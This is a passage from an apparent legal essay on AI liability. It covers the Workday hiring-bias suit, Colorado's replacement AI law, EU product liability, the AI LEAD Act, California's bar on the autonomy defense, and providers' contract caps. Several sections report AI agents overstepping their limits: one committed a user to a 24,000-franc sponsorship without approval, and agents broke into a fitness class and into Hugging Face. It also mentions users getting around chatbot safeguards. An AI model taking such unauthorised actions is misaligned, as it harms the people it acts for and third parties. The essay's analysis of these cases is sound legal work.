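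Federal employment law mainly regulates employers, and *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (Law and the Workplace, 2025) notes that Mobley does not allege that Workday was one. But the statutes also cover an employer's agents. Workday argued that it only supplied software and that its customers made the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the claim that Workday was an agent go forward, because Mobley alleged that employers had handed it a traditional part of hiring, deciding whom to reject and whom to recommend. In her view it made no difference that software did this work instead of a person. She dismissed his claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not find workers for employers. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination.

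The remaining theory was disparate impact, which the Supreme Court adopted in 1971. Under it, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if nobody intended that. Suppose a tool screens ten applicants under 40 and ten who are older, and it recommends three of the younger group and two of the older. The older group's success rate is 20%, which is two-thirds of the younger group's 30%. Federal agencies have a rule of thumb, written for race and sex rather than age, that treats a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of a problem. But these figures prove almost nothing, because five recommendations cannot divide evenly between two groups, so a tool that ignored age would favor the younger group half the time.

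If a hundred employers use the same tool with the same results, it recommends 300 of 1,000 younger applicants and 200 of 1,000 older ones. The ratio has not changed, but the odds of so large a gap arising by chance are now below one in a million. The vendor is the only company in this example in a position to see the pattern, because each employer has too little data to notice it. A rejected applicant could not prove the pattern against one employer alone.

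A plaintiff who shows a statistical disparity can still lose. Under the federal law on race and sex discrimination, the employer can defend a practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary to the business. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. Under the age discrimination law, the employer only has to show that the practice rests on a reasonable factor other than age. Disparate impact therefore differs from negligence, because the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness, and from strict liability, because the defendant can escape liability by justifying the tool. The remedies are also narrower than in tort. A plaintiff who proves only disparate impact by race or sex can recover lost pay but not punitive damages.

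In May 2025, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action on the age claim in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). People over 40 who had applied through Workday and been denied a recommendation could choose to join. Law and the Workplace put the potential membership in the millions. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, certification allowed Mobley to notify the others, and Workday can still challenge the grouping after the parties exchange evidence. Certification was not a finding that the tool was biased. Applicants had until March 7, 2026, to join, according to Wiggins Childs' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026).

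Workday has since argued that the age law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. HR Dive reported that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Lin rejected the argument, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Claims under California law also survived. The case has not reached trial, and a later appeal could remove the age claim.

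In June 2026 Workday won a ruling that attorney-client privilege covered its bias-testing data, so the plaintiffs could not have it. Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating risks. The ruling suggests that a company might instead investigate through its lawyers and keep the findings to itself. A developer testing whether its model can help make a weapon could find the same arrangement attractive.

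Mobley has also lost the support of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which backed him early in the case. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, though private plaintiffs can still rely on it.

### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado tried to prevent biased decisions before anyone had to sue. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care against discrimination and to assess their systems' effects. Governor Jared Polis signed the act while complaining that it was too complex, and the state postponed it. In April 2026 xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued to block the act. The Justice Department joined the suit, arguing that requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact was unconstitutional.

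Colorado's 2024 AI act never took effect. On May 14, 2026, Governor Polis signed a replacement that drops the act's duty of care and impact assessments, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to consequential decisions about jobs, housing, credit, health care and similar matters from January 1, 2027.

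Under the new law, an employer whose software helped it reject an applicant has 30 days to explain the software's role. The applicant can ask the employer to correct wrong personal data and to have a person reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. She has no right to have the software's score corrected. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 he must usually give the employer 60 days to fix a violation first.

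She gets information that could be useful in court, but no money. If she asks which company developed the tool, the employer must tell her if it has that information, and she can still sue under existing discrimination law. The court would then divide fault between the developer and the employer, and the developer would be liable only if the employer had used the tool as intended. Contract terms that shift one company's liability for its own discrimination to the other are generally void.

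The date when the state can start enforcing any of this is less clear. The April court order in xAI's case bars enforcement of the old act or its replacement until 14 days after the court rules on a request for an injunction. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described enforcement as still suspended. On November 20, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave January 1 as the starting date. Companies may therefore have duties in January that the attorney general cannot yet enforce. His office has also said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce objects that this promise does not bind him and asks for at least twelve months to comply. EPIC and other consumer groups have asked for stronger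 rules.

Colorado's experience fits the argument in *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) that statutes written for a particular technology tend to be brittle and that general law is usually adequate. *Mobley* partly supports this view, since Judge Lin needed no AI statute to let a claim against a software vendor proceed. But the plaintiffs have not obtained the vendor's test results under general law, and a rejected applicant may never find out that software was involved.

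### Safety risks and fundamental rights risks

In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor at the University of Vienna, offers a reason why no single rule covers all of these harms. She separates safety risks (death, injury and property damage) from fundamental rights risks such as discrimination, manipulation and loss of dignity. She thinks existing liability law can handle safety risks fairly well with some fixes. Liability for fundamental rights risks is largely uncharted, and she proposes basing it on the duties and prohibitions in AI regulation.

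Under strict liability, a court could order the developer to pay for Ellis's damaged lungs without asking whether anyone misbehaved, because the damage is a harm whatever the reason for it. A rejected job applicant has also lost something, but employers reject most applicants lawfully, so the court cannot tell whether there is anything to compensate until it knows why the tool turned her down. A rule that made Workday pay for every rejection would be absurd, and any narrower rule has to define which rejections are wrongful.

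Her distinction differs from the one between routine and catastrophic harm. Under hers, Ellis's poisoning and an engineered epidemic are both safety risks. A biased hiring tool could discriminate against millions of people and still fall far below the casualty and property damage thresholds in the catastrophe bills.

### What Europe did about each

The European Union tried to legislate for both kinds of risk but finished only the part that deals with safety. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. The directive classes software, including AI systems, as a product, which settles a question American courts are still arguing about. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. An injured person must prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that the defect caused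 the damage, but need not prove carelessness. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it, and the company must then rebut the presumption.

The EU's new product liability directive covers death and physical injury, medically recognized harm to mental health, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data that the victim did not use for work. A European teenager could therefore claim for a diagnosed illness caused by a chatbot, although the family would still have to establish causation. Claims over bad advice are harder because the directive still excludes information as such. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not a defective product after a reader followed its health column and left grated horseradish on her skin for hours. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot that gives the same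 advice is defective software or a source of bad information.

Pure economic loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability under the directive, and companies cannot claim at all. Wolf River and Mobley would both have to sue under other law, as would most businesses that lost money when a cyberattack shut down a power grid. The directive would therefore also leave out a large part of the harm from some catastrophes.

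The revision also matters for catastrophes because it abolishes countries' option to cap liability. The 1985 directive let each country cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect, at no less than €70 million. Germany set its cap at €85 million. If one defect had injured 1,000 people there and each had lost €500,000, they would have shared €85 million, or 17% of their losses. Liability for a single flaw in a widely used AI model could easily have reached the cap.

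The second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people who had to prove fault, including victims of discrimination. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some circumstances, courts could also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output, or its failure to produce one. Claimants would usually still have had to prove the fault itself. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, regards both directives as signs that legislators recognized how hard it is for victims of AI to obtain evidence.

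The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. It said it saw no prospect of agreement among the governments and the European Parliament. Industry groups had argued that the revised product rules and the EU's AI Act made another law unnecessary. Axel Voss, the member of Parliament responsible for the proposal, blamed pressure from technology companies.

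The outcome is consistent with Wendehorst's view that the two kinds of risk need different rules, but it is weak evidence for that view because the abandoned directive would also have covered physical injuries and failed for lack of political support. A European job applicant rejected by a biased tool can still sue under national equality law, which already shifts part of the burden of proof to the employer, or seek compensation for misuse of personal data. She would first have to find enough evidence to suggest discrimination, and the directive's disclosure rules might have helped her do that.

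## Who should pay, the developer or the deployer?

Derek Mobley sued the vendor of the screening software, but he could also have sued the employers that rejected him. The usual economic answer is that liability should fall on whoever could have avoided the harm most cheaply. Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor, set out this test in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Two years later, he and Jon Hirschoff restated it for courts, saying that a judge should look for the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of preventing them, and to act on the result. The court only has to pick that party, which then has a reason to work out the right precaution, whereas under the Hand formula the court has to work it out itself.

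Whether the developer or the deployer can prevent an injury more cheaply can depend on how many businesses use the model. Suppose the AI company in Ellis's case could add a chemical filter to its model for $200,000 a year, while the hardware chain could add one to its own app for $30,000. The chain's filter is cheaper if only the chain needs one, but if fifty businesses using the same model each need a filter, they would spend $1.5 million, while the developer could protect everyone for $200,000. In theory, the businesses could jointly pay the developer to add the filter, whichever party the law held liable, but in practice fifty companies would struggle to arrange that.

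The test also works badly when safety depends on both parties. If the developer has to supply the filter and the chain has to leave it switched on, a rule that holds only the developer liable gives the chain no reason to leave it on. Negligence works better because a court can ask what each company should have done.

### The answer changes with the harm

When a hiring tool is biased, the employer can often prevent the harm at the lowest cost. It decides whether to use the tool, for which jobs, and how much weight to give the score. It also knows how the people it hired turned out, which anyone would need to know to tell whether the score predicts good work. But the vendor sees results from many employers and can test for bias once on behalf of all of them. Dividing fault between the two, as Colorado's new law does, suits this harm better than holding only one of them liable.

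The question barely arises for a consumer chatbot such as ChatGPT, because one company trains the model, runs the app and sees the conversations. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes the Munich court's description of Google's AI summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Meta, by contrast, objected to SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed in 2024, arguing that many companies may shape a model after its developer releases it. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* accepts that point where someone retrains a model on their own computer to misuse it, but replies that nearly everyone uses AI through the model maker's own app or website. That is a good answer for ChatGPT but a weaker one for businesses like the hardware chain, which build their own products on another company's model.

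Suppose a tutoring company builds a chemistry tutor on a frontier model, and a user gets it to help him make a nerve agent. The user could have avoided the harm simply by not attacking anyone, but the prospect of paying damages is unlikely to deter a man planning mass murder, and he could not pay them anyway. The tutoring company can block suspicious questions and close accounts. Only the developer can find out what the model is capable of without its safeguards and remove dangerous material from the training data, and it can do both before anyone has access. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

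A statute that makes the same party liable for every harm will therefore hold the wrong party liable for some. This error matters less if victims can also sue the other party and both can pay.

### When one of them cannot pay

Suppose a jury awards a victim $10 million and finds the developer 30% at fault and the deployer 70%. The developer is solvent, but the deployer is bankrupt and uninsured.

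Suppose a victim loses $10 million, and the developer is responsible for 30% of the harm and the deployer for 70%, but the deployer cannot pay. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the victim collects $3 million from the developer and loses the rest. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $10 million from the developer, which can seek $7 million from the deployer but will recover nothing. Under channeling, the whole claim goes to one party designated by law in advance, regardless of its share of responsibility. Nuclear accident law, for example, channels claims to the operator of the power plant.

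| Rule | Developer pays | Deployer pays | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $3 million | Nothing | $3 million |
| Joint and several liability | $10 million | Nothing | $10 million |
| Channeling to the developer | $10 million | Nothing | $10 million |
| Channeling to the deployer | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

These rules also affect whether the developer tries to prevent accidents. Suppose it could have prevented this one by spending $5 million, which would have been worthwhile because the accident cost $10 million. A developer that expects to pay the full $10 million would spend the money, but one that expects to pay only $3 million saves money by letting the accident happen.

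The case against joint and several liability is that a developer only 1% at fault would owe all of a $10 million award. The developer might respond by refusing to supply small businesses, which would deprive the public of some useful products. Or it might require them to carry insurance, which would provide money to pay the deployer's share.

Most American states have abolished or limited joint and several liability. California keeps it for economic losses such as medical bills but not for pain and suffering. If a developer is 30% at fault and the $10 million award includes $4 million for economic losses and $6 million for suffering, the developer owes all of the first amount and 30% of the second, or $5.8 million. Some other states apply the rule only to a defendant whose share of fault reaches a threshold. With a 51% threshold, the developer would owe $3 million at 30% fault and $10 million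 at 51%, so a juror who wants the victim to be paid has a reason to raise the developer's share. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) tests whether jurors do this by giving mock jurors invented AI accidents, including a faked kidnapping and a loss of data.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937), a U.S. Senate bill, is the most developed federal proposal for dividing liability between developers and deployers. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It was referred to the Judiciary Committee that month, and BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists no later action.

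The bill would let an injured person recover damages from a developer on any of four grounds. Ellis could show that the developer took too little care over the system's design, or over its instructions and warnings. He could show that the system failed to match an express promise, such as an advertisement saying that it never gives dangerous advice about chemicals. Or he could show that the system was in an unreasonably dangerous defective condition when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way. This last ground is strict liability, so the developer would have to pay even if it had "exercised all possible care".

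To bring a design claim, Ellis would normally have to identify a reasonable alternative design, as the 1998 Restatement requires, and he could point to the filter. The bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", so a developer could not argue that an ability to design pathogens was not part of the product's design because it emerged unplanned during training. The claimant would still need to show that the risk was foreseeable. The bill's definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, so it would cover a false accusation like the one against Mark Walters, though the constitutional limits on libel would still apply.

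A deployer is liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modified the system, or if it caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated and that alters what the system is for or how it works. The hardware chain did neither, so even if it was careless, it would owe Ellis nothing under the bill as long as the AI company could pay. An employer that carelessly used a biased hiring tool, but as the vendor intended, would likewise owe nothing under the bill as long as the vendor could pay, although discrimination law would still apply to it. The bill therefore fits the nerve agent case much better than the hiring case.

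If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer owes whatever the developer would have owed. This rule is narrower than traditional American product liability, under which an injured person can claim against any company in the supply chain, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes. Many states already release an innocent retailer when the manufacturer can pay. The rule gives businesses a reason to avoid financially weak developers. But it could have strange results after a catastrophe, because a court must dismiss the claim against a blameless deployer only if the developer can satisfy "any likely judgment", and perhaps no developer could pay a judgment of a trillion dollars. The tutoring company could then be liable for a weapon it had no means of preventing.

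The bill is less clear when both companies are at fault. It makes each of them "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", but joint and several liability ordinarily covers the whole harm. Durbin and Hawley's section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, doesn't mention portions. In the $10 million case, the victim would get $3 million if liability covers only a portion of the harm and $10 million if it covers all of it.

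Individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue under the bill in federal court. The bill does not list companies, even though its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", so apparently neither Wolf River Electric nor a company whose systems an AI agent had broken into could sue. A newer House bill, Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

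The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict. It would let states enact stronger protections, so New Jersey could still pass its no-fault chatbot bill. A state law that shielded developers from suits over catastrophes would probably conflict with the federal right to sue, at least for claims brought under the federal act.

### What critics say about the bill

Jamie Lanphear, a defense-side lawyer at Reed Smith, thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in its current form. She objects that breaking a safety regulation would automatically make a system defective, while complying would not rule out a defect. She also objects that courts could infer a defect from the kind of accident that "ordinarily" results from one. Both provisions follow the 1998 Restatement almost word for word, so they are less radical than she suggests. Her point about the word "ordinarily" is stronger.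 People know that soda bottles do not ordinarily explode, but a language model's behavior depends on its training, its safeguards and the prompt, and nobody has established which failures are ordinary. The bill also requires the defect to have existed at the time of sale, but a system that keeps learning may not have had it then, according to National Law Review.

Lanphear also reasonably asks how a plaintiff would prove a "distortion of a person's behavior", which counts as a harm under the bill. The bill specifies only that the distortion must be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and much advertising aims to change behavior.

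The bill would also apply to harms that occurred before it became law. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, warns that this raises due process and fairness concerns. A constitutional challenge might well fail, because in *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976) the Supreme Court let Congress charge coal companies for lung disease in miners who had already left the industry. The economic objection is harder to answer, because making OpenAI pay for a chatbot it released in 2024 could compensate a family but cannot change how careful the company was when it released the chatbot.

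Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) makes the broadest complaint, that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. Supporters reply that companies now rush products to market and leave society to bear the consequences. Durbin and Hawley list endorsements from the American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, and from several parents' and child-safety groups.

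Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, make it harder to divide liability between developers and deployers. Only the developer can test the model before release, but it cannot monitor users or withdraw copies afterward. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* would hold whoever deploys such a model liable, much as farmers are liable for damage by their animals. That works for a company that builds a product on an open model, but an anonymous attacker with a downloaded copy will not pay. The AI LEAD Act would spare a developer strict liability for harm caused solely by a substantial modification. However, a change counts as substantial only if the developer could not reasonably have anticipated it, and people remove safeguards from open models so routinely that a developer should expect it. Read literally, the bill could leave open-weight developers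 strictly liable for some of the misuse they are least able to stop after release.

### California and the autonomy defense

Air Canada tried to avoid paying for its chatbot's mistake about fares by arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316) has also barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

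The measure was largely preventive. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) acknowledged that no defendant was known to have used the defense successfully. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The enacted text addresses this concern by allowing evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of any other "person or entity".

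An AI system is presumably neither of those, which matters for the victim's recovery. If a jury could assign 40% of the fault to the chatbot itself, the victim could not recover that 40% under several liability, because a chatbot has no money. AB 316 keeps the fault among parties that can be made to pay, but it does not choose between them, so the hardware chain and the AI company could still blame each other. The law firm Jones Walker points out that it also does not create strict liability. A developer can still argue that it could not have foreseen what its system did, which is close to saying that the system acted on its own.

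### When an agent does something nobody asked for

Autonomy matters most with AI agents, because the user sets a goal and the model chooses the steps. *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), which he could not pay. The organizers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

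Yao proposes that courts examine the step that caused the harm, using the agent's log of instructions, actions and approvals. They would ask whether the user had set a goal, whether a chain of steps connected that goal to the harm, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent had sought confirmation before doing anything irreversible or legally significant. The answers would place the step in one of three categories.

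If the user controlled every step, the AI was a tool, and the ordinary rules on defective products apply. If the user and the agent worked together, responsibility depends on who controlled what. Heyneman set the goal and the agent chose the means, which Yao compares to hiring an independent contractor. A customer who doesn't control how a contractor works is not usually liable for the contractor's methods. So the loss should fall on the company that let the agent commit money without a spending cap or a request for approval, unless Heyneman had knowingly given it authority to sign contracts. Sometimes a person instead carries out the AI's recommendation, as when the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Yao would hold the lawyers mainly responsible if the system had told them to verify its citations. If it had presented the invented cases as real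 without warning, the developer might share the blame.

The third category is drift, in which the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it. Yao borrows from the law on when employers are liable for their workers. A company pays when its delivery driver hits someone on the job, but not when the driver has abandoned the route for purposes of his own, which lawyers call a frolic. By analogy, the user of a drifting agent owes nothing. Yao would make the developer strictly liable for designing an agent that could drift without checking back.

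The comparison with a frolic explains why the user should be excused better than it explains why the developer should pay. A pedestrian hit by a driver on a frolic can still sue the driver, but nobody can sue an agent, so Yao has to use product liability to make the developer pay. The contractor analogy favors users who supervise least, since they have the least control. Yao partly corrects for this by assigning a larger share of fault to users who knowingly grant broad autonomy.

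Yao would also judge developers by a "Reasonable Agent" standard. The agent should ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, show how uncertain its advice is, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can alter undetected. If logs were missing, a court could draw inferences against the company that controlled them. Calabresi's test supports much of this, because a developer can build a confirmation step once for millions of users. Confirmation protects people from agents that misunderstand them, but it won't stop a user who wants nerve gas, because that user will approve each step.

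Other writers would put more of the burden on users. TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents* argues that whoever deploys an agent should answer for what it does, and a reader replied that this must include people who use agents for their own errands. Jack Solowey's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* opposes a bill that would hold AI providers responsible when their customers break securities law, arguing that blaming toolmakers conflicts with both economics and legal principle. The case for holding users liable is convincing when the user asks for the harmful act, because he can avoid the harm by not asking. It is less convincing for the Australian whose agent allegedly hacked its way into a fitness class. He could have worded his request more carefully, but he had no way to test what the agent might do with it.

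*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) explains that such cases are hard because agents weaken both the user's control over the output and the developer's ability to foresee the harm. Courts can usually assign responsibility if either is present. *Operational Agency* (2026) would judge the user's fault by how much autonomy he knew, or could have known, the agent had. The European think tank interface draws on self-driving cars, where the law shifts responsibility from the driver to the manufacturer as the driver's control declines. Under that approach, liability for the same request would shift toward the developer as agents became more independent.

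According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Senator Hawley announced plans in September for a bill that would hold companies liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly. At a hearing the next day, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability for developers.

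OpenAI was running the agents itself in the Hugging Face intrusion, so there was no outside user to share the blame. Criminal law is still hard to apply here, because federal hacking law requires proof that a defendant knowingly or intentionally gained unauthorized access. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, notes that nobody at the company told the agents to break in. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company this happened to could say it had not known its agents might do it. If a civil court accepted this reasoning, it would find each new intrusion easier to foresee than the last, and developers would gradually lose the foreseeability argument that AB 316 still allows them.

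## What do AI providers' contracts already decide?

If Sebastian Heyneman had used one of OpenAI's personal agents to get into Davos, OpenAI's contract would have made him responsible for the unwanted sponsorship. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated November 13, make users responsible for supervising its agents and for whatever the agents do on their behalf, including purchases. Yao would put much of that loss on the company that built the agent. The conference organizers never accepted OpenAI's terms, so the terms could not stop them from suing OpenAI.

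An AI provider can use a contract to limit what it pays for an AI injury. It can cap damages and disclaim warranties, which means refusing to promise that the product is accurate or fit for any purpose. It can require an indemnity, so that the customer covers the provider's losses when somebody else sues. It can also ban class actions and send disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge or jury.

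### The current terms

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) apply to people who use the companies' own apps. Businesses that build on the models accept different agreements. The table shows the May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms, reports that a newer version took effect on January 1, 2026, with the same 12-month cap and arbitration requirement. ConductAtlas also reports that Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* took effect in June 2025.

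| Contract | Most the provider will pay | Claims the customer must cover | Claims the provider will cover | Where disputes go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumers | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Business users only: other people's claims over their use | None | Arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days; no class actions |
| Anthropic, consumers | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | All users: any claim related to their use | None | Courts in San Francisco |
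| OpenAI, businesses | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence, willful misconduct and indemnities | Claims over the customer's application, inputs or outputs, or its breach of the agreement | Intellectual property | Arbitration; no class actions |
| Anthropic, businesses | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities | Claims over the customer's inputs or prohibited uses | Intellectual property | Arbitration; no class actions |

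All four contracts provide the service "as is", although OpenAI promises businesses that the service will match its documentation. Google (2026) updated its US consumer terms in July. ConductAtlas quotes a cap on Google's liability of $200 or the fees paid, whichever is greater, and an indemnity that only business users owe. Microsoft's 2023 consumer agreement was less generous, limiting most claims to one month's fees, or $10 for a free service, and it required American consumers to arbitrate disputes.

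In return, providers mostly make promises about copyright. By the end of 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were all offering to defend paying customers against intellectual property claims, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. The model's developer may therefore pay the publisher if a business's chatbot reproduces a textbook, but it has promised the business nothing if the chatbot's advice leads to a customer being poisoned.

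For a user, the caps are tiny compared with the cost of a serious injury. Someone who got Ellis's drain-cleaning advice from the free version of ChatGPT could recover only $100 of a $60,000 loss if a court enforced the cap. The ban on class actions matters more for small losses. If a faulty agent costs a million users $50 each and only one in a hundred brings a claim, the provider pays $500,000 for $50 million of harm.

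### A patient, a clinic and a startup

Suppose a clinic subscribes to a startup's assistant, which uses a frontier model to summarize medical records. A summary leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy. The doctor prescribes penicillin without checking the full record, and the patient suffers brain damage that a court values at $2 million. In the previous year the clinic paid the startup $24,000, and the startup paid the model's developer $60,000. The startup has copied the developer's 12-month cap into its contract with the clinic.

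The patient has no contract with the startup or the developer, so she can sue either of them as well as the clinic. Her easiest claim is against the clinic, because the doctor should have checked. If the clinic pays the whole $2 million, it can recover at most $24,000 from the startup, leaving the clinic or its insurer to cover the other $1,976,000. The clinic could also ask a court to make the developer contribute for its share of the fault, since the clinic and the developer never agreed to a cap.

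Suppose the patient sues the developer instead and wins the full $2 million. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement, the developer could demand all of it from the startup, because the claim concerns the startup's application and the model's output, and the cap does not apply to indemnities. If the startup has $300,000 and no insurance, it goes bankrupt and the developer bears the other $1.7 million.

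Anthropic's indemnity is narrower, but the startup might still owe something under it. Anthropic could argue that the claim relates to the patient's record, which the clinic supplied as an input. The startup would reply that the record was correct and the model ignored part of it. Under either contract, the startup could point out that California courts usually want explicit wording before making one company pay for another's active negligence.

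The startup's choice of AI provider also affects its legal position. OpenAI states that its services are "not intended" for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and it tells professionals who use ChatGPT for Healthcare to verify its output. Google's terms for developers who build on Gemini bar all medical uses, according to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas. A startup that sold a Gemini-based assistant to clinics under those terms would already be in breach of its contract with Google when any dispute began.

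Some customers get better terms. In the version of its business agreement that the US government approved in April 2026, OpenAI dropped the arbitration clause and the customer's promise to indemnify it, and agreed that the liability cap would not apply to injury or death caused by its negligence. Federal law generally prevents agencies from promising open-ended indemnities, so bargaining power is only part of the explanation. Still, OpenAI is evidently willing to sell its product without these protections, at least to one very large buyer.

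### When courts refuse to enforce the terms

Both companies concede in their consumer terms that some states do not allow all of these limits. The limits are especially doubtful for physical injury, because under the 1998 Restatement a seller's disclaimers and caps do not reduce an otherwise valid product liability claim for harm to a person. The dispute over whether a chatbot is a product therefore also affects whether a $100 cap is enforceable for such injuries.

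If a chatbot is a service, the provider has a better chance of enforcing a liability waiver, but California courts still limit what users can waive. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital required a patient to waive any negligence claim before it would admit him. The state's highest court refused to enforce the waiver, partly because he needed treatment and could not bargain. A user of a free chatbot cannot bargain either, but a court may think he needed the chatbot less than the patient needed treatment. In 2007 the same court held that a parent's signed release could not protect a city from a claim of gross negligence after a 14-year-old girl drowned at its summer camp. In 2025 it held that companies cannot cap damages for willful injury, even in contracts with each other.

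Courts can also reject a term as unconscionable, which in California requires both an unfair bargaining process and an unfairly one-sided result. Arbitration clauses are harder to defeat this way because federal law protects them. *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) arose after AT&T charged a couple $30.22 in sales tax on phones it advertised as free. California courts treated class-action bans in many consumer contracts as unconscionable, but the US Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode that rule. OpenAI's clause is easier to defend because users have 30 days to opt out, although few are likely to consider arbitration in the month they open an account.

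### Terms as a defense in the chatbot suits

OpenAI relied on its terms of use when it answered the Raine family's lawsuit in November 2025. It argued that Adam Raine had broken them by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, asking about suicide and getting around ChatGPT's safeguards. It also cited the clause under which people use ChatGPT's output at their "sole risk".

The clause is a weak contractual defense. California lets minors cancel most of their contracts, and if a minor dies, his heirs or his estate's representative can cancel them. The parents also have their own claim for wrongful death. Outside medical malpractice, California courts generally do not hold relatives to an arbitration clause that only the dead person signed, while Texas courts do. A valid release can still defeat relatives' negligence claims in California, so the families of adults who died will find it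 harder to escape the terms than the Raines, whose son was a minor.

Adam's rule-breaking may help OpenAI more as evidence than as a breach of contract. A jury could decide that his misuse contributed to his death and reduce the award, whether or not he had a binding contract. But the Raines can reply that a company that forbids teenagers to use its product without permission, but doesn't check whether they have it, should expect some to use it anyway.

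In September 2025, a mother testified anonymously to a Senate subcommittee that Character Technologies had tried to force her into arbitration because her son had accepted its terms at 15. She said those terms also limited the company's liability to $100. The company denied having argued that the limit applied to her case.

Warnings in a provider's terms can weaken a legal claim by someone who never accepted those terms. OpenAI's warning about errors helped defeat Mark Walters's libel claim, although it could not have capped his damages if he had won.

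### People who never agreed to anything

Suzanne Adams's son killed her, and her claim, unlike Adam Raine's, does not depend on her own use of AI. The same is true of a pedestrian hit by a driverless car and of nearly everyone who would die in an engineered epidemic. A contract between the developer and the attacker cannot limit what these people recover. Under the same negligence rule, a developer could therefore owe $100 for injuring a user and the full loss for injuring a stranger.

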